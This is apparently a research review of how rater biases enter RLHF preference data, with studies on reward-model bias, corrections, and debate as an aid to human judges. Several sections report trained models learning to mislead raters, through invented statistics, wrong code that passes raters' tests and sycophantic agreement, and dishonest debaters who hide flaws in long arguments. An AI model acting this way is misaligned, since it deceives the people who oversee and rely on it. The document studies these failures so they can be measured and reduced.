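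The bias may depend largely on whether the rater solves the problem before reading the answers. A rater who reads the prompt, thinks of 10 cents and then looks for an answer that matches has already committed to 10 cents and may defend it. A rater who starts by checking each answer's arithmetic is more like the people who were simply given the two prices, who hardly ever went wrong. Developers could ask raters to check each answer's main claim before choosing, though the puzzle studies can't show how well that would work with long AI answers.

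Effort may also look more useful on puzzles than it would be on other tasks. The large bonus improved performance only on the reflection test, where the intuitive answers are relatively easy to disprove, as Enke and colleagues point out. An attorney deciding which of two legal documents is better has no similarly quick check. Effort might help more with simple factual errors, which a rater can look up.

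Finally, the cue in a puzzle is part of the question, while length and tone are part of the answers being rated. Training people on one puzzle didn't help them with others, but advice about length might carry over better because it would apply to every prompt. It would also be harder to follow, because the longer answer is sometimes better. Results from puzzles can therefore suggest which remedies to try on raters, but they can't be used to estimate g for AI answers.

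### Pay and training for preference raters

Direct tests are hard to find. None of the closest 2025 studies varies pay, time, warnings or training for people who compare AI answers and then measures whether a misleading cue still affects their judgments.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) comes closest to testing whether pay removes the bias. In its experiment, 90 people recruited through Prolific compared answers from a safety dataset. The comparisons included golden questions, which are anchor items used to check on raters, and everyone could earn a bonus by getting all of them right. The two groups of 45 differed only in the type of golden question they received, and the type the paper calls "real" was better at identifying careful annotators. Because both groups could earn the bonus, the comparison doesn't show what effect the bonus had.

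*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies, mainly in theory, how to monitor annotators and design bonuses for them. They argue that checking annotators against experts works poorly for preferences, because people differ, and propose checking each annotator for self-consistency instead. A bonus for consistency would discourage random clicking, but not a steady preference for longer answers.

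*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests whether training people to judge behaviour by a particular rule makes their choices follow that rule more closely. The behaviour takes place in a simple grid world, and the rules include how much reward it collects or how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. The experiment includes no long or confident wrong answers that might tempt people away from the rule.

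Check questions could test whether carelessness explains the bias if they included pairs in which the intuitive answer is wrong and matched pairs in which it is right. If the check questions are all easy, a bonus for passing them rewards attention, but an attentive rater can pass them all and still prefer the longer answer whenever it is hard to tell which answer is correct.

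## Whether reward models absorb the bias, and whether corrections work

Reward models don't seem to reliably filter out any bias that remains in the labels despite raters' care and expertise, and training doesn't seem to reliably keep its effect small. Some evidence even suggests that the bias is stronger in the trained AI than in the labels. Several corrections have reduced biases in experiments, but mostly with simulated raters or labels from AI models.

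### From a lean in the labels to a change in behaviour

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training makes an AI more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user has said something false, so an answer can either agree or correct the user. As before, ideal training with a penalty λ for drifting multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The change in how often the AI agrees is

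$$\frac{p\,(1-p)}{Z}\,\left(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

Here p is how often the AI agreed before training. The two m terms are the averages of $e^{r/\lambda}$ over agreeing and over correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Sycophancy rises if $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the larger m term. If the AI almost never agrees with false claims, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so training changes this little whichever answers the reward model scores higher.

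When the penalty is strong and training changes the AI only slightly, whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on whether agreeing or correcting answers have the higher average score. Shapira and colleagues trace this to one property of the labels, the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer across all pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer. Sycophancy rises if this average is positive and falls if it is negative. The result assumes unlimited labels that fit the Bradley-Terry model, though a weaker version allows for some misfit.

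If agreement adds g to an answer's score and being right adds q, an answer that agrees with a false claim scores on average g − q more than one that corrects it. Training therefore makes the AI more sycophantic when the bias prevails (g is greater than q). A bias that only persists (g is above zero but less than q) still does harm, but comparing the AI before and after training would hide it. Suppose an AI agrees with false claims half the time and λ is 0.5. If q is 0.97 and there is no bias, training would cut the agreement rate to 13%. If g is 0.77 instead, training would cut the rate only to 40%, which still looks like progress. If q is 0.66 and g is 1.07, the rate would rise to 69%.

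The average log-odds can have the opposite sign from the log-odds in most pairs. Suppose raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where that answer is absurd. The log-odds are 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth. The average is −0.09, so weak training would slightly reduce sycophancy.

Stronger training can reverse the effect on agreement because it favours the few highest-scoring answers. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0, while 95% of agreeing answers score −0.5 and the other 5% score 3. Agreeing answers score lower on average, and with weaker training (λ = 10) the AI learns to agree less. With stronger training (λ = 1) it learns to agree more, because it concentrates on the rare agreeing answers that score 3.

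Shapira and colleagues tested part of this chain with public reward models. They added a user's false belief to each question, generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and compared the average scores. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had an AI write several answers and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

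This supports the claim that reward model scores affect behaviour. The experiment didn't measure any rater's choices, so the effect of raters on those scores remains theoretical here. A reward model might favour agreement on a third of prompts because its raters did, or because it fails to distinguish true answers from false ones.

The researchers also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt labels the answers, because people favour answers that match their own beliefs. That would fit the finding that Chatbot Arena's voters, who write their own prompts, favour agreement more than Community Alignment's annotators do.

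### How much a small lean can matter

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) show in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* why even a lean of a few percentage points could matter. They propose that raters under strain, for example after reading distressing material, may come to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional reassurance. If 20% of judgments come from raters in this state, and those judgments are 15 percentage points more likely to favour the reassuring answer, that answer's overall share rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%.

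The reward model then scores the reassuring answer higher by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Training multiplies the odds of the reassuring answer by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$. With a λ of 0.1, that is a factor of 3.3, so an AI that gave the two answers equally often before training would give the reassuring one 77% of the time afterward.

An audit could easily miss a shift this small. Detecting a 3-point lean takes more than 1,000 independent judgments, and raters who share an employer, schedule and material may not be independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The margin of error would then be about 14 points.

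The paper proposes this effect but does not measure it. All the inputs are illustrative, including the 20%, the 15 points and the correlation of 0.1. The evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, not from comparing AI answers. The paper predicts that raters' preference for reassurance grows with exposure to distressing content, but only companies with records of individual raters could test this. However, the arithmetic applies to any cue that shifts choices by 3 points, and the measured effects of length are much larger.

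### Whether ordinary checks would notice

Two obvious ways to catch bad labels are to ask raters about their choices and to check how well the reward model predicts labels it hasn't seen. Wenbin Wu (2026) tested both methods in *Aligning to Illusions*.

In the first experiment, 50 people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked why they chose it. On four trials per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead. People didn't report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never reported one. One participant chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When the page instead showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

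Some of the 91% of choices seem to have reflected real preferences rather than being arbitrary. In 34.5% of cases, people gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen, even though they didn't object to the page. Another 21% gave reasons that fitted only the swapped answer, and 35.5% were too vague to classify. Participants also couldn't see the two answers together after choosing, which raters on a professional platform might be able to do. The result is still a problem for any plan to ask raters whether they stand by their choices.

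For the second check, Wu took about 160,000 HH-RLHF pairs, reversed a random share of the labels and trained reward models on the result. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved with 16% of labels wrong in a small model and 33% in a larger one. Accuracy, the usual measure of how often a reward model picks the preferred answer in unseen pairs, changed little. The small model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. It reached chance only at 50%, when the labels contained no information.

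This check gave no clear warning at any reversal rate below 50%, because the same answer still wins. If 70% of raters prefer an answer, reversing 30% of the labels at random leaves 58% in its favour and reduces the score gap from 0.85 to 0.32. More sensitive statistical tests detected reversals even at 10%, but they required several reward models or one trained on clean labels.

The small reward model relied more on length as more labels were reversed. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. Random reversals don't favour long answers, so perhaps length is the easiest pattern to learn when the reversed labels obscure the others.

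Wu's reversals were unrelated to any cue, so the experiment doesn't show how hard a directional bias would be to detect. It could be harder, because the labels a developer holds back for testing come from the same raters. Suppose half the pairs are congruent, with 85% of labels correct, and half are incongruent, with 40% correct. A reward model that always picks the right answer would match 62.5% of the labels, while one that always follows the cue would match 72.5%, so a developer relying on this test would choose the biased model.

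### Raters' mistakes before and after training

Bowkis and colleagues warn that training could also make the raters' job harder, if it leaves mainly the mistakes they miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence of this. People judged an AI's answers from before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, the AI answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the AI wrote a program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to test it. Participants earned more money for correct judgments.

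The researchers used three rewards. Two came from reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of passage and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded the AI for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled the tests people wrote when checking programs.

| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
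|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved of the trained AI's answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. In the first row, the raters ended up wrong more often than right.

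Carelessness doesn't explain the change. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained AI's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The first reward didn't come from hurried labels either, because the people whose verdicts it imitated had no time limit.

The AI had become better at arguing. It invented plausible statistics and stopped contradicting itself when it defended a wrong answer. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the AI misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the problem.

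These were small models from 2023 and early 2024, and raters judged one answer at a time instead of comparing two. The study doesn't report g for any cue, so it can't show how outdated an earlier estimate would be after training.

### What later reward models still favour

More recent reward models have some of the same biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the best available, and found that length, sycophancy and overconfidence still distorted their scores. The order of answers and the styles of particular AI models also affected the scores. A simple adjustment inside the reward model, which needed few labels, reduced some of the biases but not others, and did not make the model's other judgments worse.

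A reward model can exaggerate a bias in its training labels. In the preference data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, people chose an answer with a list or similar structure over one without 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon over one without 54.4% of the time. Reward models trained on this data then chose between answers that differed mainly in one such feature. Across five features, having more of the feature correlated positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36) and slightly negatively with people's (−0.12).

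This difference suggests that reward models may not simply copy raters. The people who judged the rewritten pairs hadn't labelled the training data, so part of the difference may be between two groups of people. But a reward model may also treat jargon as a sign of expertise because expert answers in its training data often contained some. It would then reward jargon even when a rater could see that the extra terms added nothing.

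In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard reward model trained partly on biased pairs preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Discarding suspicious pairs reduced these preferences but made the reward model substantially worse on a general test, presumably because those pairs also contained useful information about quality. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how training can strengthen quality and bias together when good answers contain hidden biases.

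### Teaching a reward model to dislike a cue

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to undo the exaggeration with rewritten training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had a certain cue and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, leaving the preferred answer and the label unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

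Before the extra training, the reward models' choices differed from the majority vote of three people on an average of 39.4% of test pairs. Afterwards, they differed on 32.5%, and general performance hardly changed.

| Cue | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| Structure | +4.7 points |

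The method made the results for sycophancy and structure slightly worse because it can overshoot. The cue is always in the losing answer of each new pair, so the reward model learns to penalize it rather than ignore it. That helps with vagueness, because the reward models favored vague answers far more than people did. But they already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did, and structured answers about as often, so penalizing those cues moved the models' choices away from people's.

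If the people in the test liked flattery too much, a reward model that disagreed with them more often may have improved rather than failed. Bharadwaj and colleagues can't tell, because they judge the model against what most people chose. Their correction can stop a reward model from being more biased than its raters, but it can't detect an error that the raters share.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) extends this approach to cues nobody has named in advance. It generates explanations of a reward model's choices, picks out those that seem unrelated to quality, and adds the corresponding features to rejected answers. The human label again determines which answer should win, so training also reinforces any mistakes in the labels.

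### Weighting labels by how biased they look

Horter and colleagues designed their method for questions on which most labels are wrong. It gives a label less weight when an AI judge flags the chosen answer as reflecting a cognitive bias. For their main experiment, they took about 29,000 multiple-choice test cases on 29 biases and reduced each to two options, the least biased answer and the most biased one. For each case, they generated three labels favoring the biased option and one favoring the other. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model, and counted how often that model chose the correct option on new questions.

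With variable weights, the language model was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any of this training. With the same weight for every label, it was right only about 2% of the time, even though a quarter of the labels were correct. Training had amplified the bias by pushing the model to give the higher-scoring answer almost every time.

The method also worked with other mixtures of labels, though less well as the biased labels became more common:

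| Biased labels for each correct one | Accuracy with equal weights | Accuracy with variable weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The correction depended on the judge assessing the chosen answer as well as the question. When Horter and colleagues used weights that reflected only whether the question was likely to mislead people, on a smaller dataset of 205 questions, accuracy was 9.4%, no better than with equal weights.

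#### Where the correct answers came from

The method's success depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. Across the 29 biases, the rank correlation between the judge's accuracy and the improvement was 0.84. For the 21 biases on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points. For the four on which it was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most 1 point. One would expect this nearly all-or-nothing pattern if the judge has to be right about 75% to 81% of the time to overturn a three-to-one majority.

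The judge therefore seems to have supplied most of the information about which answers were correct. Each pair contained the correct answer and the answer a biased person would give, so a judge that identified the biased answer had also identified the correct one. The simulated labels favoured the wrong answer by the same margin on every question, so all the information about which answer was right had to come from the weights.

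The clearest evidence for this comes from the experiment with equal numbers of biased and correct labels. The labels cancelled out, so only the judge's verdicts could push the model toward one answer. The judge was right on 82.2% of pairs in a separate set of questions, and the trained model was right on 82.7% of the test questions. The match may be partly luck, but we would expect it if the model had simply learned the judge's opinions. Training a model on the judge's verdicts without the simulated human labels would test this, but Horter and colleagues don't report doing so.

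The researchers also used 20 known answers per bias, 580 in total, to correct the judge's systematic mistakes. That is a small number compared with 29,000 questions, and being able to correct so many judgments with so few known answers would be useful in practice. But a developer would need examples of each bias and an AI that could recognise it, or at least get it wrong consistently.

An accurate judge didn't guarantee an accurate model either. On the smaller dataset, ChatGPT 5.2 judged 98% of pairs correctly, but the trained model was right only 49.2% of the time. That was 8.3 points better than the untrained model, but the difference wasn't statistically significant with only 21 test questions. The training set was probably too small for the model to learn much.

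Horter and colleagues also added noise to the judge's scores until it was right only 57% of the time. The weights still did more good than harm by their measure, which compares the average benefit on pairs the judge got right with the average damage on pairs it got wrong. But they only recalculated the weights, without training new models. When wrong labels outnumber correct ones three to one, a small average benefit isn't enough to change which answer wins.

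In one test, the model trained on the smaller dataset answered 100 anchoring questions from the larger one, which came from a different source. It got 44.3% right, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model. The improvement was significant, but anchoring was one of the biases in its training data, so the test doesn't show whether the model would resist a bias it hadn't encountered.

#### Treating bad labels as outliers

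Some methods look for bad labels without a judge. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024), Bukharin, Hong and colleagues let a reward model set aside a few labels that don't fit the rest. They prove that it can find the true scores if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset, for instance if it only triples when the dataset grows tenfold.

A shared bias violates this assumption. If raters are wrong on 45% of incongruent pairs, collecting ten times as many of these pairs produces ten times as many mistakes. When most raters give the biased answer to a question, the correct labels look like outliers.

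### Setting the reward for each behaviour

Gaebler and colleagues use interpretable rewards, in which each named behaviour has its own weight, so they don't have to decide which individual labels are wrong. They tested whether changing one weight would change the trained AI as intended.

To reduce sycophancy, the researchers modified the reward to penalise answers that an AI grader scored as sycophantic. They used this reward to pick the best of several answers to each prompt, then trained the model to imitate those answers. To measure sycophancy, they asked models to rate a text from 1 to 5 after the user had said that they liked or disliked it. A model free of sycophancy would on average give the text the same rating either way. The penalty substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models they trained. The gap also narrowed for arguments, although the training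 used only poems and mathematical solutions. Some of it remained even with large penalties, partly because the AI grader sometimes gave the more sycophantic answer a lower sycophancy score.

In a second experiment, Gaebler and colleagues tested whether ordinary reward models absorb a directional bias. They had models recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They then reversed a growing share of the preference labels that went against the stereotype. The AI trained with ordinary reward models recommended stereotypical jobs more often as the share grew. It also began to recommend films along gender lines, although none of the labels concerned films. The AI trained with rewards based on named criteria changed its recommendations little in either task.

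So an ordinary reward model learned the bias and applied it to a subject its labels never covered. A bias in one kind of prompt may therefore spread to others, and developers need to test a correction on prompts beyond those used to develop it.

Gaebler and colleagues' correction worked because they already knew which way to correct the ratings. They had decided that a user's opinion shouldn't affect a rating and that gender shouldn't affect a job recommendation. That kind of decision can't settle whether the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 5 cents or 10. The labels in these experiments also came from AI models or deliberate reversals, not from raters' actual mistakes. And training a model to imitate the best of a fixed set of answers is a weaker test of the reward model than full reinforcement learning, in which the AI can search for answers that exploit the reward model's errors.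 The researchers leave that stronger test for later.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No single published study appears to have measured real raters' errors on incongruent pairs, fitted a correction to those errors, and tested the corrected reward model on a new kind of question.

| Study | Source of the bias | What decided the right answer | Tested beyond the training material? |
|---|---|---|---|
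| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Reward models that differ from people | A majority of three people | Only on the same five cues |
| Horter and colleagues | Simulated labels | Answer keys and an AI judge | New questions about one of the same biases |
| Gaebler and colleagues, sycophancy | Rankings by AI models | The researchers' decision to penalise it | Yes, on a new type of text |
| Gaebler and colleagues, gender | Deliberately reversed labels | The researchers' decision that gender shouldn't matter | Yes, on films instead of jobs |

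Simulated labels are convenient because researchers know exactly how wrong they are, but they are simpler than real ones. In Horter and colleagues' main experiment, every question misled the simulated raters by the same three-to-one margin. Real raters would do well on some questions and badly on others, and a cue might sway only some of them. Their mistakes might be easier to correct, because the labels would be mostly right on some questions, or harder, because the judge might favor the same wrong answers.

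Other researchers have used people's labels as the standard for corrections. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how much individual labels affect a reward model, and uses experts' feedback to analyse feedback from non-experts. This could find mistakes that experts avoid, but it would miss biases that experts and non-experts share, such as a preference for longer answers.

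Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, start with many labels from a biased AI model and a few from people, whom they treat as correct. Where an item has both labels, the difference between them helps to estimate the AI's bias. With few human labels this estimate is noisy, so it can be better to remove only part of the bias. In their simplified analysis, the best share to remove is

$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

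where B is the size of the AI's bias, S measures the noise in the estimate and n is the number of trusted labels. If S is 100 times B², the best share is 20% with 25 trusted labels, 50% with 100 and 90% with 900.

A developer could use the same mathematics by treating human raters' labels as the many biased ones and the known answers to anchor items as the few trusted ones. The formula would then give a rough idea of how many anchor items a correction needs. But Frankel and colleagues assume that the trusted items are a random sample of the same kind of prompts as the rest. Puzzles with known answers are not a random sample of what people ask an AI, so 900 of them could give a precise estimate of raters' bias on puzzles but not of their bias on ordinary prompts.

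## Whether debate and other help work on counterintuitive questions

A developer who can't correct the labels because the right answers aren't known could still help raters judge better. Since 2019, studies with human participants have tested debates, single advisers and guided research. These methods help most when people start without an opinion, but on a counterintuitive question they start with a wrong one.

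### Physics problems that mislead careful judges

The earliest of these experiments used questions that attentive people often get wrong. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in late 2019 that used problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, which take careful thought but little mathematics. In one problem, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside is floating in water. Does the water level fall, rise or stay the same when the cube melts?

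The water level stays the same. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water. The air in the bubble weighs almost nothing, so a cube containing 90 grams of ice pushes aside 90 grams of water, or 90 cubic centimetres. When the ice melts, it becomes 90 grams of water and exactly fills the space the cube had taken up below the surface. The bubble makes the cube float higher but doesn't change how much water it pushes aside.

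The researchers wanted questions that no simple argument could settle. That would rule out the bat-and-ball problem but not the ice cube problem, whose solution won't convince a judge who doubts that floating objects displace their own weight.

They aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They set the target that high because they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, not just a statistically detectable one.

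At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters in any form they liked. Even capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate did not reliably find the truth. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or change the subject, and judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

The team then made each round focus on one disputed claim from the round before. This made evasion harder, but dishonest debaters could still exploit vague wording. For example, one debater argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The ice does sink lower, but the ice and air together displace the same amount of water as before, so nothing overflows. The dishonest debater could use "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone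 or the ice and air together, depending on which step was under attack, and the honest one had too little space to explain this.

The team's solution was cross-examination. The honest debater questions a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the claim, and can show the judge the answer. The copy doesn't know which step the honest debater will attack later, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from sinking ice to overflowing water. Human debaters can't copy themselves, so the researchers approximated this by replaying the debate from an earlier round whenever an answer seemed to have changed.

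Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in several practical examples, but they give no accuracy figure for it, and the 90% was only a target.

### Long arguments that defeat an honest debater

Dishonest debaters could still win by making a long argument with a hidden flaw. This is called an obfuscated argument, and later theoretical work tries to overcome it. Barnes ran into an early case while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. Without friction, the distances had to be equal, because any difference would make a perpetual motion machine possible. But the dishonest side could cite Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that water squirts further from one pipe. The honest side was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't identify the error.

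In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a general way to build such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the false answer were right and has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater then defends this claim with others of the same kind. After enough steps, either the current claim happens to be true, or the argument rests on so many false but plausible assumptions that it can support almost anything. As far as the researchers could tell, this method worked for every physics question they were studying.

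Suppose an argument splits in two at each of six levels, which gives 64 final claims, and only one of them is false. An honest debater who can't tell which half contains the flaw has to guess at every level, and has a 1 in 64 chance of reaching the false claim. The judge will almost always examine a true claim and conclude that the argument is sound.

Judges can't just distrust long arguments, because honest arguments can be as long as dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano mapped out several honest arguments, and two of them already had about 30 claims each when less than half of the structure was filled in. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask.

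This is a particular problem for counterintuitive questions, because an expert may know the answer through a concept that a layperson has no reason to trust, such as the impossibility of perpetual motion. An argument for the wrong answer, built from simpler steps that the layperson could check, may be so long that even the expert can't find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano had no solution. In the newer protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the honest side needs to know only which smaller claims the outcome depends on, not which are false. This result is theoretical, and nobody appears to have tried the protocol with people on problems like these.

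### Debates about stories the judge has not read

The first clear successes came from a different kind of question. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges about science fiction stories they hadn't read. For each question, two debaters who had the story defended different answers. They could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team.

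The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for one answer. The researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Advisers arguing for the wrong answer deceived them 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate had no advantage (judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies), partly because GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers.

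The wrong answers were tempting to people who had seen a little of the story, and most people who had only 45 seconds to look at it got these questions wrong. But the judges hadn't seen any of the story, and in 91% of debates they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Michael and colleagues note that they didn't test judges with strong prior views.

They attributed 29% of the wrong verdicts in debates, and 24% of those in consultancies, partly to a dishonest speaker who exploited a judge's mistaken intuition. That is about seven debates and six consultancies, too few to show whether debate protects people from such errors.

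In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the one another model rated most persuasive. People chose correctly 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference to accuracy.

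Two features of the study make 88% an optimistic figure for ordinary raters. Khan and colleagues started with 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and explained their decisions well. Judges could also rely on the quotations, because software checked them against the story. Without that check, the researchers point out, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot. The ice cube problem has no text to quote. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Google DeepMind got no positive results for debate on tasks without a hidden text, although the judges there were AI models.

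### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judge factual claims about the disease. Each person gave an answer, then heard either two AI debaters or one AI adviser, and answered again. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with an adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

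Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. This is only limited evidence that debate helps people overcome a false belief, because the sceptics were nearly as accurate as the others beforehand (62.0% against 64.2%). General scepticism about COVID-19 evidently didn't lead people to the wrong answer on most of these claims. For example, a sceptic could easily judge a claim about the weaknesses of cloth masks correctly.

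People who began with a confident wrong answer are more like those who are sure the ball costs 10 cents. Debate corrected 33% of wrong answers given with at least 70% confidence, compared with 62% of those given with less than 40%. A single adviser corrected 42% of the confident errors, though the difference from debate could be due to chance. Debate's advantage came mostly from leading fewer people to abandon right answers. Among people who were confident and right, 13% changed to a wrong answer after a debate and 27% after hearing an adviser.

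The starting belief mattered more in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that someone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft or that no one ever had. They then chose between two specific claims, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will tend to choose the claim about research. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, and chose again.

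Across 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 45 with a false general belief, it rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of their answers were still wrong. Another 80 people questioned a single adviser, whom the researchers had assigned to one of the two claims. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

The debate group started below 50%, so its accuracy might have risen even if people had just guessed again. But people who guess again are as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. The published percentages show otherwise for debate:

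| Help | Wrong at first, then changed to right | Right at first, then changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Single adviser | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate therefore helped people change their minds toward the right answer more often than the wrong one. The adviser changed more minds, but toward the wrong answer about as often as the right one.

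Still, only about a third of the wrong answers were corrected. Some of the answer key is also disputable, because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them. One statement labeled true is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, which a well-informed person might reasonably question.

Pooling judgments helped where most judges had started with a true belief. Carro and colleagues formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate and weighted each vote by confidence, which gave 65.3% accuracy overall. Groups in which most members held the false general belief were right only 44.4% of the time. Letting people discuss the debate did not measurably improve accuracy further.

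Debate improved accuracy for some AI judges and reduced it for others, so AI judges may not be a reliable substitute for human ones. Carro and colleagues cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) as evidence that debate helps an AI judge only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### An adviser who is usually right

In all of these consultancies, the adviser was wrong about half the time. People who use AI systems, by contrast, know that the AI is usually right. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people can catch the mistakes of such an adviser.

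The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers. Participants first gave a probability for each answer, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning. The researchers told participants that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75% were correct. Participants then revised their probabilities, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools, and gave a final judgment.

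Half the participants also got a list of six questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its own answer. The list did not improve accuracy. People who got it were right 73% of the time, and the others 74% (p = 0.19). In the first of two waves of participants, people with the list did slightly worse (72% against 74%), but the second wave showed no such difference.

Anyone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. Participants did about 16 hours of research each and scored no higher.

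For the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the research questions in its guidance would lead a non-expert towards the right answer, rising to 55% among those it had marked as high priority. Recchia and colleagues also suggest that the list of research questions may have led people to work through it mechanically instead of thinking critically about the answer.

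#### Research that strengthened the wrong answer

On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong, though less so than when it was right. The researchers call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

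That reasoning is sound, even though it sometimes leads to the wrong answer. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and a person who researches its answers finds a contradiction in 30% of the cases where it is wrong and never where it is right. If they find no contradiction, they should raise the probability that the AI is right from 75% to 81%.

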